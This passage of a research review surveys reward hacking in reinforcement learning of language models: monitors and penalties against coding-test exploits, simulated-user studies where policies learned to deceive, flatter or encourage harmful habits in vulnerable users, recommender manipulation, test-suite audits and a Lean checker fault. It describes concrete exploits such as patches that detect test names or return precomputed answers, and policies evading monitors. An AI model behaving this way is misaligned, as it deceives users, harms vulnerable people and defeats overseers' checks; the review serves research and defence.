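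*The Verification Horizon* calls a pass "clean" if the monitor flagged nothing in the trajectory, and "hacked" if it flagged something. On three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the monitor reduced hacked passes from 28.57 to 0.56 percent of trajectories on average. Clean passes rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. Adding the two kinds gives the share of all trajectories that passed the tests:

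| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | All passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% | 60.5% | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The run without the monitor scored almost eight points higher on the tests, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred it. The policy from that run triggered the monitor in 38 percent of its trajectories, and about three quarters of those trajectories passed the tests.

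Clean passes increased because far fewer trajectories were disqualified, so the gain does not mean that the monitored policy became much better at fixing bugs. Among trajectories that the monitor did not flag, about 65 percent passed in the first run and 61 percent in the second. The increase is still a benefit, because nearly all of the monitored policy's trajectories were now unflagged, and these passed about as often as before. The comparison is slightly unfair to the monitored policy, because the other policy may have attempted mainly the easier problems without shortcuts.

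The result is less certain because the same monitor determined both the penalty and which passes counted as clean. If the policy had learned a trick that was missing from the list, passes that used it would count as clean. Regular updates make this less likely, but the reviewing model can add only tricks that it recognises. The monitor can also flag legitimate work, because programmers have honest reasons to read a repository's history. Checking a sample of unflagged passes, either by hand or with a monitor not used in training, would show how much of the 60.53 percent was sound.

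### Lists in place of rules

A policy can also exploit a test suite without touching the tests or looking anything up. Helff and colleagues studied this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists the cars of several trains and whether each train travels east or west. The model must write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train travels east if it has a red car". An ordinary verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the correct directions.

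A model can satisfy this verifier by listing the eastbound trains by name, even though it was instructed to find the underlying pattern. For example, if train 0 has a red car and travels east, and train 1 has a blue car and travels west, the statement "train 0 travels east" classifies both trains correctly but doesn't apply to trains outside the puzzle.

Helff and colleagues detect such lists by applying the same answer to a second puzzle, in which every train and car has a new name but the colours and other attributes stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original puzzle and fails the renamed one.

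GPT-5 and Olmo 3, two model families trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, produced such shortcuts. Models without that training, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, produced none. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini also produced more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, from none at the low setting to 32 at medium and 84 at high.

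Some lists were written as rules, but each part of the rule picked out one particular car. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have created pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler possibility is that a task that requires a rule encourages any answer written as one.

To test whether the verifier caused the habit, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model with Olmo 3's training pipeline and changed only the verifier. Comparing finished models could not settle the question because these families differ in much besides their rewards. With the ordinary verifier, the reward on the original puzzles diverged from the reward on the renamed ones midway through training, and the gap kept widening. When the reward came from renamed puzzles, the gap stayed close to zero.

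This is good evidence that the verifier can create the shortcut and that a better program can prevent it. But renaming leaves colours and lengths unchanged, so it would not expose a long list that identified each train by its own combination of attributes. Renaming also works only because the researchers knew exactly which changes should not affect a correct rule. For ordinary software, the nearest equivalent is to run the program on inputs the policy has not seen, which requires someone to know the right outputs.

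### How large a penalty has to be

Developers who cannot close a loophole can try to make it unprofitable. Suppose a pass earns 1, and the developer subtracts a penalty λ whenever a monitor flags an answer. The monitor flags a share d of exploits and, by mistake, a share f of honest answers. If an exploit always passes and an honest attempt passes with probability p, honest work earns more on average only when

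$$p - f\lambda > 1 - d\lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda\,(d-f) > 1-p$$

The condition is hardest to meet on problems the policy seldom solves, where p is small. *Steering RL Training* set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, so λ was 1. In one set of runs, the researchers randomly flipped 10 percent of a perfect monitor's verdicts, which gives d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. By this formula, exploiting the loophole still had a higher expected reward than attempting a real solution on any problem the policy solved less than 20 percent of the time. With 30 percent of the verdicts flipped, that threshold rose to 60 percent.

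Raising the penalty λ above 1.25 would remove the incentive to exploit on every problem with the first monitor, and raising it above 2.5 would do so with the second. But a larger penalty would also take more reward from honest answers flagged by mistake. GRPO gives one reward to a whole answer, so a mistaken penalty also discourages whatever was good in it.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to almost zero, and the policy solved more problems than one trained without any loophole. When 10 percent of the monitor's verdicts were randomly flipped, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15 percent. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only 80 percent of the time during training, yet no run with the probe's penalty learned to hack. Random errors let some instances of every exploit go undetected, whereas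 the probe may have caught the same exploit nearly every time or reacted to signs that preceded it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, was right only about half the time during training. It still caught 85 to 95 percent of the hacking, so its penalty gave some protection, but it also flagged so many honest answers that the policy learned much less about programming.

The researchers also tried discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them. This reduced programming ability slightly less than penalising them did, but hacking emerged more often. Even with a perfect monitor, the hacking rate rose to 0.9 percent. The monitor removed only wrong solutions that passed by replacing the tests, so the policy could still earn reward for correct solutions that also replaced the tests, which reinforced the behaviour.

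The formula treats d as a constant, but a policy can learn to lower it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that when violations increase reward even after penalties, further training can make an agent better at evading its monitor. The LeetCode runs showed hints of this. In those where hacking emerged, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one such run, the answers became unusually long, and the judge was worse at grading long answers. There were few such runs, and the researchers do not consider the evidence conclusive.

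Penalties could do less damage if they applied only to the offending part of an answer. The Qwen Team tried this with a token-level penalty. Cursor instead inserts a hint where the model went wrong, then trains the model to make the same predictions without the hint as it would with it. Cursor reports using this method for coding style and communication, so its effect on reward hacking is unknown.

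### Repairs compared

The experiments used different models and measures, so the size of one effect cannot be set directly against another. They do show which repairs worked in their own setting:

| Repair | Experiment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close the loophole | *Steering RL Training* | About 0% hacking, against 79% with the loophole open |
| Grade on a renamed version of the puzzle | Helff and colleagues | Gap between original and renamed puzzles stays near zero |
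| Penalty with a perfect monitor | *Steering RL Training* | About 0% hacking |
| Penalty with 10% of verdicts flipped | *Steering RL Training* | 15% hacking on average; one run in three learned to hack |
| Discard answers that a perfect monitor flags | *Steering RL Training* | 0.9% hacking |
| Monitor with a growing list of patterns | *The Verification Horizon* | Hacked passes fall from 28.57% to 0.56% |
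| Training prompt that invites the exploit | *Steering RL Training* | Some runs hack little afterwards, others almost always |

Closing the loophole is the best repair when possible, because it requires no detector that the policy could evade and takes no reward away from honest solutions. But developers first have to know that the loophole exists. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for loopholes before training by fuzzing the verifier, which means testing it with many deliberately awkward inputs. This is meant to catch defects such as running only the tests that the policy can see, or accepting printed text as proof that a program works. Fuzzing will miss exploits that nobody thought to generate, but it takes much less effort than discovering a fault after a full training run.

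Inoculation prompting looks less useful for preventing exploitation itself. The prompt that best prevented exploitation on LeetCode problems described the loophole explicitly, and it also reduced programming ability the most. A developer who knows a loophole well enough to describe it can usually close it. Anthropic used such prompts to stop exploitation from spreading to other behaviour, which the LeetCode experiments did not test.

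Bad tasks also encourage exploits, because a faulty test can reject every honest fix. The Qwen Team had a model inspect each bug-fixing task for unclear instructions and for tests that did not match them. Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to have these faults. After the team filtered out bad tasks, the policy did better on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third. Finding out how many tasks accept wrong code requires a separate audit of the tests.

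### Whether any fixed reward can last

The Qwen Team concludes from its work that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". It argues that every verifier only approximates what people want, and that a stronger policy is better at finding where the approximation fails. Developers must therefore keep rebuilding the verifier as the policy improves.

Some results in *The Verification Horizon* fit this claim. In the run without a monitor, the pass rate could stay high while clean passes fell sharply late in training. Cursor's account of increasingly sophisticated workarounds also fits the claim. But *The Verification Horizon* compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor. A third run whose monitor kept its original list throughout would test the claim more directly.

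The paper's theoretical support is too weak to justify calling reward hacking "inevitable". The paper cites work by Skalse, whose theorem shows that exploits exist but not that training will reach them. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do. That limit applies equally to code from weak and strong policies, so it cannot explain why a verifier would fail over time.

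Greater ability gives the policy little to exploit when the task is to find the exact answer to a sum and a program compares that answer with the right one on a machine the policy cannot reach. It is much more plausible that greater ability leads to more exploitation when the task is to repair software or build a whole application, where tests cover only part of what the user wants and the environment is full of files, tools and network connections.

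### How common such exploits are

Models do not learn to exploit the reward in every training run that allows it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to learn these exploits through reinforcement learning was harder than the group expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one programming problem to another. When it trained models directly on examples of hacking, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised the behaviour far more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

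This result is compatible with the LeetCode experiments, where a Qwen 3 model learned to hack in every run without a remedy. In those runs, one trick worked on every problem, so the policy did not have to generalise from one kind of exploit to another. Similarly, in the trigger-word experiments, an error that applied to every prompt did the most harm. The 79 percent figure therefore reflects this loophole more than it reflects small models in general.

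Company reports rarely allow even this much comparison. Cursor gives two examples but no rates. Federico Cassano, who led research on its earlier Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model behaves differently when it recognises an artificial environment and tries out tricks to get a better reward there. Owen (2026), relying on a report in *The New Stack*, writes in *What Liquid AI's test-cheating model means for you* that Liquid AI, another model developer, has said one of its models gamed coding tests and then recognised the sandbox it was running in. Neither account gives the number of runs, the share of answers affected or what happened after a fix.

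The Qwen Team's figures are the most complete from a large developer, but they cover only one company's models and the behaviours its own reviewers looked for. Developers choose which runs to publish, and they have more reason to write about a striking exploit than an uneventful run, which would make exploits look more common than they are. They may also withhold embarrassing cases, and they cannot report exploits they did not notice, which would have the opposite effect. Published cases therefore cannot show what share of all training on code execution goes wrong, or whether they overstate or understate it.

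## Experiments with simulated users who give the reward

A chatbot company can stop a model from changing users' ratings directly, but the model still writes the messages that users rate. Training may therefore teach it to get good ratings by hiding bad news as well as by helping.

Researchers can seldom test this on real people. Each round of training needs fresh reactions to the latest version of the policy, and a version that had learned to encourage drug use would have to talk to people who use drugs. Many experiments therefore replace users with formulas or language models. Researchers then also know what each user wanted before the conversation began, which logs do not record. However, a simulated user's reactions depend on its formula or prompt, so these experiments show how a given kind of reaction changes the policy during training, but not how many people react that way.

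### Thumbs from a language model

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in four settings. A language model played the user, and its instructions described what that user would like:

| Setting | Instructions for the simulated user | What the policy learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
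| Therapy, with a user tempted by drink, theft or gambling | Wants the chatbot to approve of the habit | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking, with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Dislikes errors | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Rates replies by emotion, and may later report having enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
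| Political questions | Prefers answers that match the user's ideology | Agree with even the most extreme views |

A rating model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on the user's behalf. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, because language models were very bad at following instructions to give thumbs only occasionally. They then trained the policy with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs of answers to the same prompt. The updated policy talked to new simulated users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

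The original model had already been through safety training and behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets. The trained policy called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

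The booking result is partly due to its set-up. The tool failed every time, and the policy's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. But the original model had seldom lied when given those instructions alone, so the ratings also made a difference.

### Two users in a hundred

Few people who seek help with drinking want a therapist to approve of it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a majority of users who wanted the chatbot to advise against the habit and a minority who wanted approval. Notes at the start of each conversation described the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when the minority made up 2 percent of users, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

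The other 98 percent of users did not prevent this because the policy can treat the two groups differently. Good advice to independent users earns high ratings regardless of what the policy tells gullible ones. The selection of examples may also have given gullible users more influence. The published algorithm ranks all conversations together and uses the top sixteenth (6.25 percent) as positive examples. If every conversation with the 2 percent ranked that high, those conversations would make up almost a third of the positive examples.

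In follow-up tests, half of the users were vulnerable, and the policy learned to recognise them without a description of their character. It relied on the wording of their messages or on an arbitrary sign, such as preferring red to blue. When both groups started with identical messages, it could only judge from how the conversation went, and it made more mistakes. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

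Tests that average over ordinary prompts can miss behaviour this selective. On public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the policy trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. Written reasoning was also a poor guide, because when Williams and colleagues asked one therapy policy to explain its motives before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The policy had not written any reasoning during training, so the ratings had not rewarded these excuses directly.

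### Safety data and a judge's veto

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. These did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75 percent of the data. But they improved the policy's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have believed that the safety examples had worked.

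The other remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation and the researchers removed those it classified as harmful before training. They tried basing the check on a plain question, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale, and also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy then learned to steer users away from booking. When one user worried about monkeys at temples in Bali, the policy planned to suggest other dates or destinations. The vetoing model was shown the failed tool call and instructed that hiding an error was deceptive, yet it allowed many such conversations.

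For therapy and politics, the vetoing model caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A likely reason is that, among these, the conversations closest to being vetoed got the highest ratings, so each round could move the policy a little further in that direction.

### Recommenders that change their users

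Williams and colleagues don't call these results "tampering" because they reserve that word for deeper and more lasting changes in people. Their conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over up to ten turns was too unstable to show much more harm. A system that chooses what people read every day has more time to change them, and earlier research on recommender systems had examined that possibility.

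In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) start with a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. Its score can rise if it predicts better, or if its user base becomes easier to predict because users' interests change or some users leave. If training rewards only the current prediction, the algorithm should have no incentive to influence future users.

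Krueger and colleagues used a small game to test whether this protection holds. A learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point on the next turn, so a learner trained only on the current reward should not cooperate. Under ordinary training, learners did not cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners then cooperated, because those benefiting from their own earlier cooperation scored well and were less likely to be replaced.

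In a simulated news service, the same addition made click predictions more accurate, but users' interests drifted faster and further. A company could create a similar pressure without noticing, for instance by training on immediate reactions and then keeping the version with the best retention a month later.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of influencing users then goes to the next learner. This is similar to decoupled approval, which separates an action from the feedback it corrupts. Swapping largely removed the problem in the small game but did not work well in the news simulation.

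Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, explain why remedies for reward tampering do not work for user tampering. In a causal diagram like those Everitt and colleagues use, the path from a recommendation to later clicks goes through the user's opinions and does not change the reward function. Developers cannot remove this path because the algorithm learns by observing how users respond. They could reward the clicks expected from a fixed model of the user's original tastes, but the recommender would then ignore any interest the user developed independently.

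Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender to show each simulated user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Citing research on social media, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. The recommender first tested which way a user leaned. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, although these earned few clicks, and in the second half of the session it showed articles from the user's own side. It did not follow this pattern with a centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

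A simple rule that recommended ten articles at random, then stayed with the most-clicked source, earned about as much total reward as the trained policy. Polarising people therefore added little to the policy's reward, yet repeated training runs kept producing policies that polarised them.

### Putting a price on changed preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it is deployed. The researchers train a model on logs of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate those changes. The reward gives credit for choices that users would also have valued with their original preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed from a random feed. The paper treats both sets of preferences as "safe" points of comparison.

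They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table shows how much value the chosen items had by each standard:

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender produced the most engagement, with items that the users would originally have found worthless. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent, which is more than the slight loss the paper describes. When the policy trained on the learned model of users, as it would have to in practice, the penalty reduced engagement by about 14 percent. The learned model also made the unpenalised recommender look safer than it was, though it still ranked the two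 recommenders correctly.

The method depends on knowing how clicks reflect preferences, which developers can only assume. It also penalises good changes in preferences, such as when someone discovers a love of chess through recommendations, because the person's preferences have moved away from both points of comparison. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will wrongly penalise some harmless recommenders.

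### Sales pitches, campaign messages and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models with eight billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies who chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write the message that the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

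The table gives the results for text feedback. Approval is how far above 50 percent the trained model scored in direct comparisons with the original model. GPT-4o checked messages against the source material and flagged misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other tasks. In the last column, the audience had demographic profiles instead of biographies.

| Task and model | Gain in approval (points) | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
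| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% | +77% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% | −3% |

Approval rose in every row, and false claims rose in most, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The paper's headline figures for sales and elections pair the gain from one training run with the harm from another, so the rows above are a better guide.

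Some of the relative changes rest on very few messages. Each test used 1,024 items, so the increases in sales amount to about four extra misleading pitches per model. El and Zou repeated the checking three times, but this measures how consistently GPT-4o checks, not how much the result would vary if they retrained the model. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where about 32 more were false. One trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

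Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so gaining approval does not always require false claims. The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the source material, so it could not penalize invented details. Real customers sometimes can, for instance when they buy a phone case described as silicone and find that it is made of something else.

### Simulated users as judges

A language model that plays a user and produces the reward is a learned judge. The policies may therefore have exploited faults in the judge, as when a lone brace counted as 0.3, instead of learning to manipulate people. Results with the second audience partly support this objection, because several harms shrank or disappeared when El and Zou described the same kind of simulated public differently. They also acknowledge that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style.

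The recommender studies simulated users with formulas, which have no preferences about text, and policies still learned to influence them. But the researchers had built the weakness into the formulas, so these studies show that training can find a human weakness if people have it. They don't show that people do have it.

In the therapy experiment, too, the rating model scored approval highly because its prompt said the user wanted it. It simulated an unwise person correctly, so the result depends less on faults in the judge than on whether such people exist and rate chatbots this way. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users is enough to cause the problem, and their 2 percent result supports this. Steering users away from a booking looks more like exploiting a fault in the judge, because a real traveller who had asked for a flight might well be annoyed.

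The most direct way to check whether a gain in persuasiveness with simulated users is real is to show the same messages to real people. El and Zou did this with Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, and the simulated buyers had preferred it 55.9 percent of the time. The gain was therefore real, but the study does not show whether the false claims in the pitches caused it. Repeating the comparison with only the accurate pitches would help answer that.

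Other evidence from people supports these findings. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and programming questions. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update, which suggests that real users can reward flattery.

A second language model is a weaker check, because the policy that Liu and colleagues trained also fooled a judge that was not used in its training. Researchers could instead change the information given to the simulated user. If the user were told that no ticket existed before it rated the chatbot, lying about the booking should stop earning a high rating, but a trick that exploited the rating model itself would probably still work.

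## Audits of tests and proof checkers used as rewards

Weaknesses in a test suite are easier to establish than those in a simulated user, because researchers can seldom tell whether real people share the simulated user's weaknesses. With a test suite, an auditor can write a wrong program and see whether it passes. Audits look for these false positives before training starts, or in data that developers have already trained on.

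### How an audit works

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) audited 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task has a description of the bug (the issue), a set of tests, and the fix that the project's programmers accepted. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the accepted fix, and was asked to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue.

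Rajan ran 127 patches, and 25 of them passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks. A passing patch can be correct, and some were copies of the accepted fix, so Rajan compared each one with the accepted fix, first as text and then by running both. To run them, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch gave a different result from the accepted fix on any input.

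On three tasks, every patch that passed was the accepted fix. Excluding them leaves 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4 percent. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, lacked this comparison and reported 28.6 percent. Zhang quotes a range of 25 to 28.5 percent from that earlier version.

Some exploits were blatant. One patch checked which functions were running and changed its behaviour only if it found the names of two tests. Another returned the word "memoryview" for every input of a certain type because the test used that word.

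Attacks can miss weaknesses that a simpler method finds. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and ran the graders on them. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and the attacks had exposed none of them. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations the task required were missing.

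### Stronger attackers find more

Rajan repeated the attack on the 49 tasks with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and then again without showing it the accepted fix. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a differently behaving patch | Tasks where the difference appears in a case from the issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
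| Sonnet 5.5, accepted fix hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. The last row is closest to training conditions, because a policy in training doesn't have the accepted fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 often wrote the real fix by accident or from memory, and 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the accepted one.

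Even this attack resembles training only loosely. Rajan asked the attacker to cheat, while developers normally ask a policy for a real fix. But a policy makes far more than three attempts during training, and each success makes similar attempts more likely. An audit therefore measures how exposed the tests are to an attacker of a given strength, not how much damage training on them would do.

One way to check an audit is to see whether other models pass the flagged tasks more often. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap exists because a task has to be passable before anyone can hack it. When Rajan compared hackable tasks only with other passable ones, a modest difference remained, and it was clear only after combining all three attack runs.

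### Different behaviour and wrong behaviour

A patch can behave differently from the accepted fix and still be acceptable. In one Django task, the issue described the expected behaviour when a user passes an empty list. The accepted fix handles every kind of empty collection, while the attacker's patch handles only lists. Rajan classed this as borderline. When Rajan counted only the Sonnet 4 patches that looked like real hacks to a human reader, the rate fell from 22.4 to 16.3 percent.

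The distinction matters more for data that has already trained a model. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, learned from 5,016 trajectories that its developers kept because the final patch passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of them, leaving out patches whose text matched the accepted fix:

| Finding | Trajectories | Share of the 873 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaves differently on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
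| Behaves differently in a case from the issue | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made the final judgment on the 169 cases, classing 60 as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. The harmless cases involved differences such as the order or formatting of results, and in 15 of them the patch followed the issue more closely than the accepted fix did. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32 others, which gives a range of 6.4 to 10.5 percent. No person labelled these cases, so the range shows only how far two related models disagree.

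The serious wrong fixes included one that removed security checks from a login service and another that detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. In a second set of training data, from R2E-Gym, the same method classed 5.4 percent of the checked trajectories as wrong fixes. A similar but stricter review found 2.3 percent in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. Two of the nine wrong fixes there came from tasks whose tests were unrelated to the issue, so a patch that ignored the bug earned full reward.

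The rule for confirming an error can affect an audit's result more than the data does. On DeepSWE, another benchmark of software tasks, Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models as wrong, or 0.9 percent. Rajan counted a patch only if it differed on a stated requirement and three model reviews found it wrong. Rajan notes that a different audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5 percent of passing attempts on the same benchmark, using different attempts and a different rule. Readers need to know how the auditors decided before treating either figure as the error rate of DeepSWE's tests.

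### Repairs that reject the right answer

Adding tests to a weak test suite can stop it from rewarding exploits but make it reject correct code. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to block the known exploits, then ran each one on the accepted fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) failed on that fix. One required a function to decode special characters when its documented purpose was to encode them.

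A language-model judge did not reliably catch these mistakes. In the run without a check on the accepted fix, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but when Rajan ran the tests, they had repaired only one. Across all the repair runs, 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked an exploit could be checked by execution, and only 31 of those were correct.

Rajan keeps a new test only if the accepted fix passes it and the exploit fails it. A later search of SWE-agent-LM's training data brought the number of wrong fixes to 324, and Rajan obtained tests that met both conditions for 290 of them. Each test blocks one known exploit, but others may remain. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 still found exploits for 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled.

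### Training on leaky and hardened tests

In July 2026, Zhang tested whether training on weak tests does any harm. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that come with about three tests each, and about 105 extra tests per exercise that another project had written. Zhang trained one group of models on the original, weak tests and another on the extra tests alone. Both groups started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the same 250 exercises, with five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the largest acceptable loss before collecting the data.

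Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the leaky tests. Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that had earned reward from the leaky tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.57 percent were actually wrong. Most of the others had failed because the extra tests were faulty, used invalid inputs or expected a particular convention. Under Zhang's first set of rules, almost 69 percent had counted as wrong, but that share fell as the review found more faults in the tests.

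Hardening the tests had almost no measurable effect on what the models learned. On 292 exercises not used in training, the models trained with hardened tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90 percent interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

Zhang's explanation is that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. Several observations support this:

- The share of reward going to wrong programs was as high in the first steps as in the last.
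- Untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on 9 of the 11 most persistent errors.
- Sixteen sample programs per exercise, drawn before training, predicted well which exercises would reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80).

GRPO helps explain why the errors didn't spread, because it gives a correct program and a wrong one in the same group the same advantage if both pass. Only about 12 percent of the groups with any passing programs had passing programs that were all wrong. Each error was also specific to one exercise, unlike a trigger word that works on any exercise.

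The sampling method takes few resources and shows developers which exercises' tests to check. On exercises it flagged as leaky, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other exercises. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for 18 exercises would remove about half of the false rewards.

The small effect on skill is harder to generalise. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and limited the conclusions to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Such models may be too weak to invent exploits like the patch that looked for the names of tests, and short exercises offer few opportunities for such exploits. Zhang also trained the two other models for 800 steps and found no growth in false rewards, although the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in one of them.

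Both groups also improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points over the starting model, depending on the benchmark. That left little room for a difference between them, and a true gap of 0.74 points would be a quarter or more of the gain. Results on longer tasks may differ. Rajan cites Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three collections of software tasks and reported better training results.

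### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is the strictest kind of execution-based reward because it examines every step of an argument, while a test suite tries only a limited number of inputs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a theorem and its proof are both code, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check whether that statement matches the intended problem. The software around the kernel can also report success for a proof that the kernel never checked.

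*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known case of the second kind. The researchers used GRPO to train provers with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified. To their surprise, the smaller model solved 13 university competition problems from PutnamBench that the larger one had not. They noticed that the smaller model often used particular functions for handling the sizes of finite sets, and presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

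In May 2025, Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reported on a Lean discussion forum that three of DeepSeek's proofs were invalid. Zhu traced the failure in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used:

1. The proof called `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for useful results. Lean filled the unproved part with a placeholder, marked in a way that implied it had already reported an error, although it had not.
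2. The proof also mixed up two levels in Lean's hierarchy of types, which caused a real error.
3. Lean hid the real error because it contained the marked placeholder and so looked like a consequence of an earlier one.
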